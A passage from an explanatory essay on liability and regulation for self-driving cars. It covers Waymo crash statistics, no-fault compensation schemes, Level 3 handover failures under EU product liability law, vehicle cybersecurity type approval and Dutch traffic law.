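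In the invented example, if a serious accident costs €500,000 and a car drives 200,000 kilometres in its life, 60 accidents per billion kilometres come to €6,000 per self-driving car, compared with €10,000 per car with a human driver. A manufacturer that paid for every accident could add €6,000 to the price, and a buyer whose insurance became €10,000 cheaper would still be better off. But the manufacturer has to be able to predict the €6,000. If it does not know how often courts will find a defect, or how much they will award, it may prefer to wait. Uncertainty may therefore delay the cars more than the expected cost does.

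Lohmann and Schellekens propose much the same procedure. The victim claims from the holder's compulsory insurer, which can then claim from the manufacturer. They disagree mainly about the Swedish scheme. Lohmann objects that it sets aside the deterrent function of liability and may cost more, and asks for further research. Schellekens acknowledges both drawbacks but gives more weight to complete and simple compensation.

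### Are driverless cars safer now?

Schellekens proposed a rough measure of when automated cars had become safer than human drivers: the amount that insurers pay out per kilometre. He recognised that this could mislead, because payouts might fall even if accidents became rarer but more severe, a trade-off that society might not accept.

The closest available study, by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, compared third-party insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo helped assess its own product, and the figures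 count claims without measuring their cost. According to Washington's *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026), NAMIC, an association of American insurers, still wants credible data on frequency, severity and repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently.

Teoh and colleagues made a newer comparison at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund and which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as independent and nonprofit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report a crash to the police because they want to avoid a higher premium. The three researchers therefore read the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable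 person would have called the police. They found that 159 of the 736 crashes met or might have met this standard. Sixty-four of the 159 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, this comes to 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers. The method requires subjective judgement and relies on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish little or none, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

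In *Safety Impact*, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The institute found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but its benchmark for human drivers was 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 3.77. Waymo's benchmark is higher because it includes an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

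Waymo's cars therefore meet the statistical standard on the city streets where they operate. The single-accident standard is harder to check. Teoh and colleagues point out that their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it shows how people actually drive rather than how well they could. They judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. A good driver might have avoided those, and perhaps also some that another road user mainly caused. Under the single-accident standard, a court could hold the company liable for all of these crashes, however many its cars had prevented elsewhere.

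## No-fault compensation, failed handovers and hacked cars

### Compensation without a liable party

In 2015, Schellekens proposed a plan in which an insurer pays the victim and liability law stays in place behind the insurance. He went further in *No-fault compensation schemes for self-driving vehicles* (2018), suggesting that it may be unnecessary to ask who is liable for an accident with a self-driving car, because a no-fault compensation scheme can take over the functions of liability law.

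This is a bolder claim, because the scheme would have to help prevent accidents as well as pay for them. Much therefore depends on its design. Schellekens emphasises that no-fault schemes "come in many shapes and forms", and the choice between them has consequences for policy.

According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), several countries already have no-fault insurance for accidents at work, medical injuries or all personal injuries, and victims there lose access to the courts. Swedish traffic insurance still lets victims sue. The schemes for self-driving cars in a British statute and an American proposal differ greatly.

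Britain passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in July 2018, three months before Schellekens' article came out. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then claim from the manufacturer. Ciacli reports in *Liability for Self-Driving Cars* that Schellekens classes the Act as a no-fault scheme and sees protecting victims as the main reason for it.

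In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), Pearl proposes a public fund for the United States, modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines.

| | British Act of 2018 | Pearl's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The car's insurer | A fund run by the federal road safety agency |
| Where the money comes from | Premiums, plus what the insurer recovers from the manufacturer | A tax on sales of fully autonomous cars |
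| Whether the victim can sue the manufacturer | Yes | Not after claiming on the fund |
| Why the manufacturer would prevent accidents | The insurer can claim from it | It must share data and work on better designs to get the fund's protection |

Pearl describes a minor crash in California in 2016 that shows the kind of dispute such schemes avoid. A Google test car pulled out to get around some sandbags and scraped a bus. The employee on board had seen the bus coming and expected it to slow down or stop. In a lawsuit over the car's safety, a court might have to decide whether a good driver would have waited. Under the British Act, the bus company would need to show only that the car caused the collision.

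That is easier but can still lead to a dispute. If two cars move into the same lane at once, someone has to decide which car caused the crash, and the parties can always argue about what an injury is worth. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle*, critics of no-fault insurance see little practical difference between it and litigation.

In Britain, too, the question of who is liable comes back later, between the insurer and the manufacturer. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, therefore calls the Act a "sticking-plaster solution", but sees an advantage in it that its drafters may have missed. It makes no sense for a victim who has lost £3,000 to sue if she would need £20,000 of expert evidence to prove a software error. An insurer with forty such claims against one manufacturer has £120,000 at stake and can use much of the same evidence for all of them. Morgan expects insurers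 to become indirect regulators in this way. This supports Schellekens' view that recourse keeps pressure on manufacturers, but it gives insurers no reason to spare the careful ones, which he had hoped they would do.

Morgan also objects that the Act treats two technologies differently when they carry the same risk. A cyclist hit by a human driver has to prove fault, but a cyclist hit in the same way by a self-driving car does not. This could affect premiums. If human drivers cause 100 accidents and are at fault in 80 of them, their insurers pay for 80. A fleet of self-driving cars that causes 90 accidents over the same distance is safer, but its insurers pay for all 90.

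Pearl's fund does remove the question of liability for victims who take the money. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle*, insurers would then lose their right of recourse and could only reclaim earlier payouts from the victim's award. The tax does not replace the pressure that liability and recourse put on manufacturers. Suppose two companies sell equal numbers of cars. Each car from one company causes €6,000 of injuries over its lifetime, and each car from the other causes €3,000. A flat tax of €4,500 per car covers the total, but the maker of the more dangerous cars pays €1,500 too little per car, and its competitor pays €1,500 too much. Prevention would depend mostly on what the agency did with the manufacturers' data.

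Joining the fund is voluntary, and victims with large claims and good evidence have the most reason to sue instead. Manufacturers could therefore still face the lawsuits they fear most. Pearl expects that most people will join anyway, and hopes that the fund will give courts "breathing room" to adapt product liability law to automation. It is hard to have both, because courts adapt the law by deciding cases, and they would have few to decide if most people joined the fund.

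The British design is closer to what Schellekens wanted in 2015. It keeps recourse and, unlike most of the national schemes he had compared, covers people injured in the self-driving car.

### A warning that comes too late

Ciacli reads the British Act as excluding cars that drive themselves but need a person to take over on request, such as the Audi A8 of the time. Engineers call this Level 3, which roughly matches the "high" automation of Schellekens' 2015 article. In 2022 Schellekens asked whether a failed interaction between driver and car can be a defect under the 1985 directive on product liability.

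Suppose Daan's car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour while he answers email, which the manual allows as long as he can take over when the car alerts him. The car sounds an alarm four seconds, or about 110 metres, before it would reach a queue of traffic. Daan needs seven seconds to put the laptop down, see what is happening and brake, so his car runs into the back of Els's car and injures her.

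Els was in a car, so the Dutch rule that protects cyclists and pedestrians does not help her. She could sue Daan for carelessness, but Ciacli points out how hard it is to prove that a reasonable person would have reacted two seconds sooner. Morgan adds that someone supervising a car cannot always be as aware of the road as someone driving it. It may be unjust to blame a person for failing to meet a standard that no human could have met.

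That leaves the manufacturer, though nothing in its car broke. The sensors worked as designed, and Daan did what the manual allowed. The defect, if there is one, is a design that gave him too little time. The 1985 directive tests a product against the safety people can expect, which depends partly on how the company presented it. If the advertisements showed people working at the wheel, users could expect the car to cope with a lapse of concentration. For the reason Schellekens gave in 2015, a line in the manual telling Daan to stay alert would make little difference.

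The company could also expect Daan to use the car without paying attention, since it sold the car for that use. Its engineers had to allow for the time a distracted person needs to look up and understand the situation.

The date the car came on the market matters too. If Daan's car dates from 2025, a 2028 model that detects queues earlier does not make it defective. But an attentive driver in 2025 would have seen the queue in time, so a court that compares the car with a good driver in the same accident would probably find a defect.

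The case is harder if the alarm came fifteen seconds before the car reached the queue and Daan had fallen asleep. The manufacturer could say it gave him enough time. Els could reply that people with nothing to do will predictably doze off, and that the car should have been able to stop safely without him. In effect, she would be arguing that a car with high automation is defective because it lacks full automation. A court might well reject that argument, since the directive does not require every car to be as safe as the safest one available.

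If Els does prove a defect, Daan's slow reaction does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her, because a producer remains fully liable even when a third party contributed to the damage. Her main problem is proving the defect and showing that an earlier alarm would have prevented the crash. The record of when the alarm sounded may be on the manufacturer's computers.

The new Directive 2024/2853 makes this easier. Once Els has made her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove in full, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The manufacturer can rebut each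 of these presumptions, for instance by arguing that an alarm that sounded when its engineers intended did not malfunction.

The directive also settles that software is a product, which was unclear under the old rules. Ciacli cites a leading English textbook that counted software as a product only if it came on something physical, such as a CD. On that view, a driver might have a claim over an update installed at a garage, but would have none after downloading the same update. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that controls a car's software after the sale can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

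Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that come on the market after that date. Daan's 2025 car stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030. A separate AI liability proposal would have made fault easier to prove in claims over damage caused by AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Hacked cars and type approval

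*Car hacking* (Schellekens, 2016) starts from an event in the summer of 2015, when two American hackers took over a car's engine and brakes remotely through the mobile phone network. Others had done this before, but only with physical access to the car. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. Schellekens asks whether manufacturers are doing enough against such threats and, if not, whether and how regulators need to intervene.

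Regulators have good reasons not to leave the security of car software to the market or to liability law. Buyers can compare cars on price and fuel consumption, but they cannot see how well the software resists an attack. Unlike a worn brake, a software weakness is present in every car that runs the software, so one attacker may have caused many accidents by the time victims sue.

One of the article's subjects is type approval, which gives an authority a lot of power because a manufacturer may not sell a vehicle model until the authority has checked and approved it. Type approval suits brakes better than software, because a braking test remains informative for years, while a car that was secure when it was approved may be vulnerable a month later because someone has found a new weakness.

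The rules that followed are meant to solve this by requiring checks on the company as well as the car. According to INCIBE (2024), Spain's cybersecurity institute, two United Nations regulations that took effect in the EU in July 2024 require all vehicles to have a cybersecurity approval before sale there. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the main requirements, and Regulation 156 covers software updates.

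Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its *cyber security management system*, the procedures by which it finds and handles risks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. The manufacturer must then assess the risks of each model, including those from suppliers, and take proportionate measures against them. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the assessment was incomplete, or if the manufacturer tested its security measures too little or supplied too little information.

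Manufacturers must also watch for attacks and new weaknesses in cars already on the road and deal with them "within a reasonable timeframe". The management system must cover a model until the last car of that type is no longer in use, which can be decades after production ends.

Words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave national authorities a lot of discretion, so a manufacturer could look for the most lenient one. To prevent this, each authority must put its assessment methods in a shared database before it first grants an approval under them, and the others have fourteen days to comment. If a manufacturer first obtained approval for a model before July 2024 and could not have developed it under the new procedures, it only needs to show that it gave security adequate consideration.

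Vellinga and Mulder (2025), in *Under Attack*, doubt that these rules are strict enough. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires connected products such as smartphones and washing machines to meet minimum security requirements, including free security updates. It excludes cars on the assumption that the vehicle rules protect people equally well. Vellinga and Mulder challenge this assumption and ask whether a phone might end up more secure than a car. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also finds material gaps in type approval. It reports that in February 2026 the European Commission published a risk assessment for connected and autonomous vehicles, listing fourteen main risks.

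The concern now extends beyond accidents to spying. In November 2026, Dutch ministers answered parliamentary questions about a publication by the country's intelligence service on the possible use of modern cars for spying (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Leijen over de AIVD-publicatie*, 2026).

The new product liability directive helps people injured by a hacked car. The court takes cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether the car was defective, and the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. In Britain the insurer pays first. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), it can limit its liability if the accident resulted from an unauthorised modification or a missed software update, and it can recover money from the person responsible. This gives owners a reason to install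 updates, which neither type approval nor product liability does.

### Driverless cars on Dutch roads

Els would at least have someone to sue for damages. Nynke Vellinga of the University of Groningen explains a more basic problem with Dutch traffic law in an interview with Posthuma (2025), *Traffic law must be completely overhauled for self-driving cars*. The Road Traffic Act of 1994 addresses its rules to the driver, who must obey them and answers for violations, so in a car without a driver the rules apply to nobody.

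Vellinga suggests borrowing from shipping, where the captain remains responsible while someone else steers. She would also expect owners to install updates and check the sensors, and manufacturers to design cars that become harmless when something fails, just as level crossing barriers close in a power cut. She told the University of Groningen in 2024 that legislators could adapt compulsory motor insurance to handle compensation. Schellekens had proposed the same starting point nine years earlier.

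In a letter to parliament in May, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), the government also accepts that the traffic rules are based on human behaviour and do not provide a suitable framework for automated vehicles. For now, companies can test such vehicles on public roads only with a *safety driver*, who may sit in the vehicle or supervise it remotely but must be able to take over.

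Experiments with a vehicle that has nobody on board require a ministerial permit, according to *Self-driving cars and criminal liability* by the law firm Law & More. The permit lasts at most three years and specifies the roads, times and weather conditions. It can suspend many traffic rules, but never the prohibitions on dangerous driving and on causing death or serious injury through one's own fault. Whoever counts as the driver must still obey both, even when supervising remotely.

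In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised", initially for the Netherlands only. The authority classifies it as driver assistance, although "FSD" stands for "full self-driving". The driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

The ministry invited bids in March 2026 for trials in public transport and freight, where drivers are scarce. In technical assessments, vehicles must behave like a careful and competent driver. Schellekens thought courts might prefer a similar comparison with a good driver, but here an authority makes the comparison before an accident rather than a judge afterwards. The minister also wanted to put a bill for wider testing out for consultation in 2026, later than planned.

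So far the EU has approved automated vehicles only in limited numbers and for four kinds of use. From 2027, under new United Nations rules, manufacturers can apply for approval of a wider range, including cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Approval gives a car access to the European market, but each country still decides under what conditions cars may drive themselves on its roads. The Dutch ministry is still working out the conditions for the Netherlands. Schellekens warned in 2015 that such national differences could cause disputes. Since June 2024 the Netherlands has chaired an informal forum in which more than twenty European countries compare their plans for driving licences, liability and traffic fines, but the forum cannot bind them.
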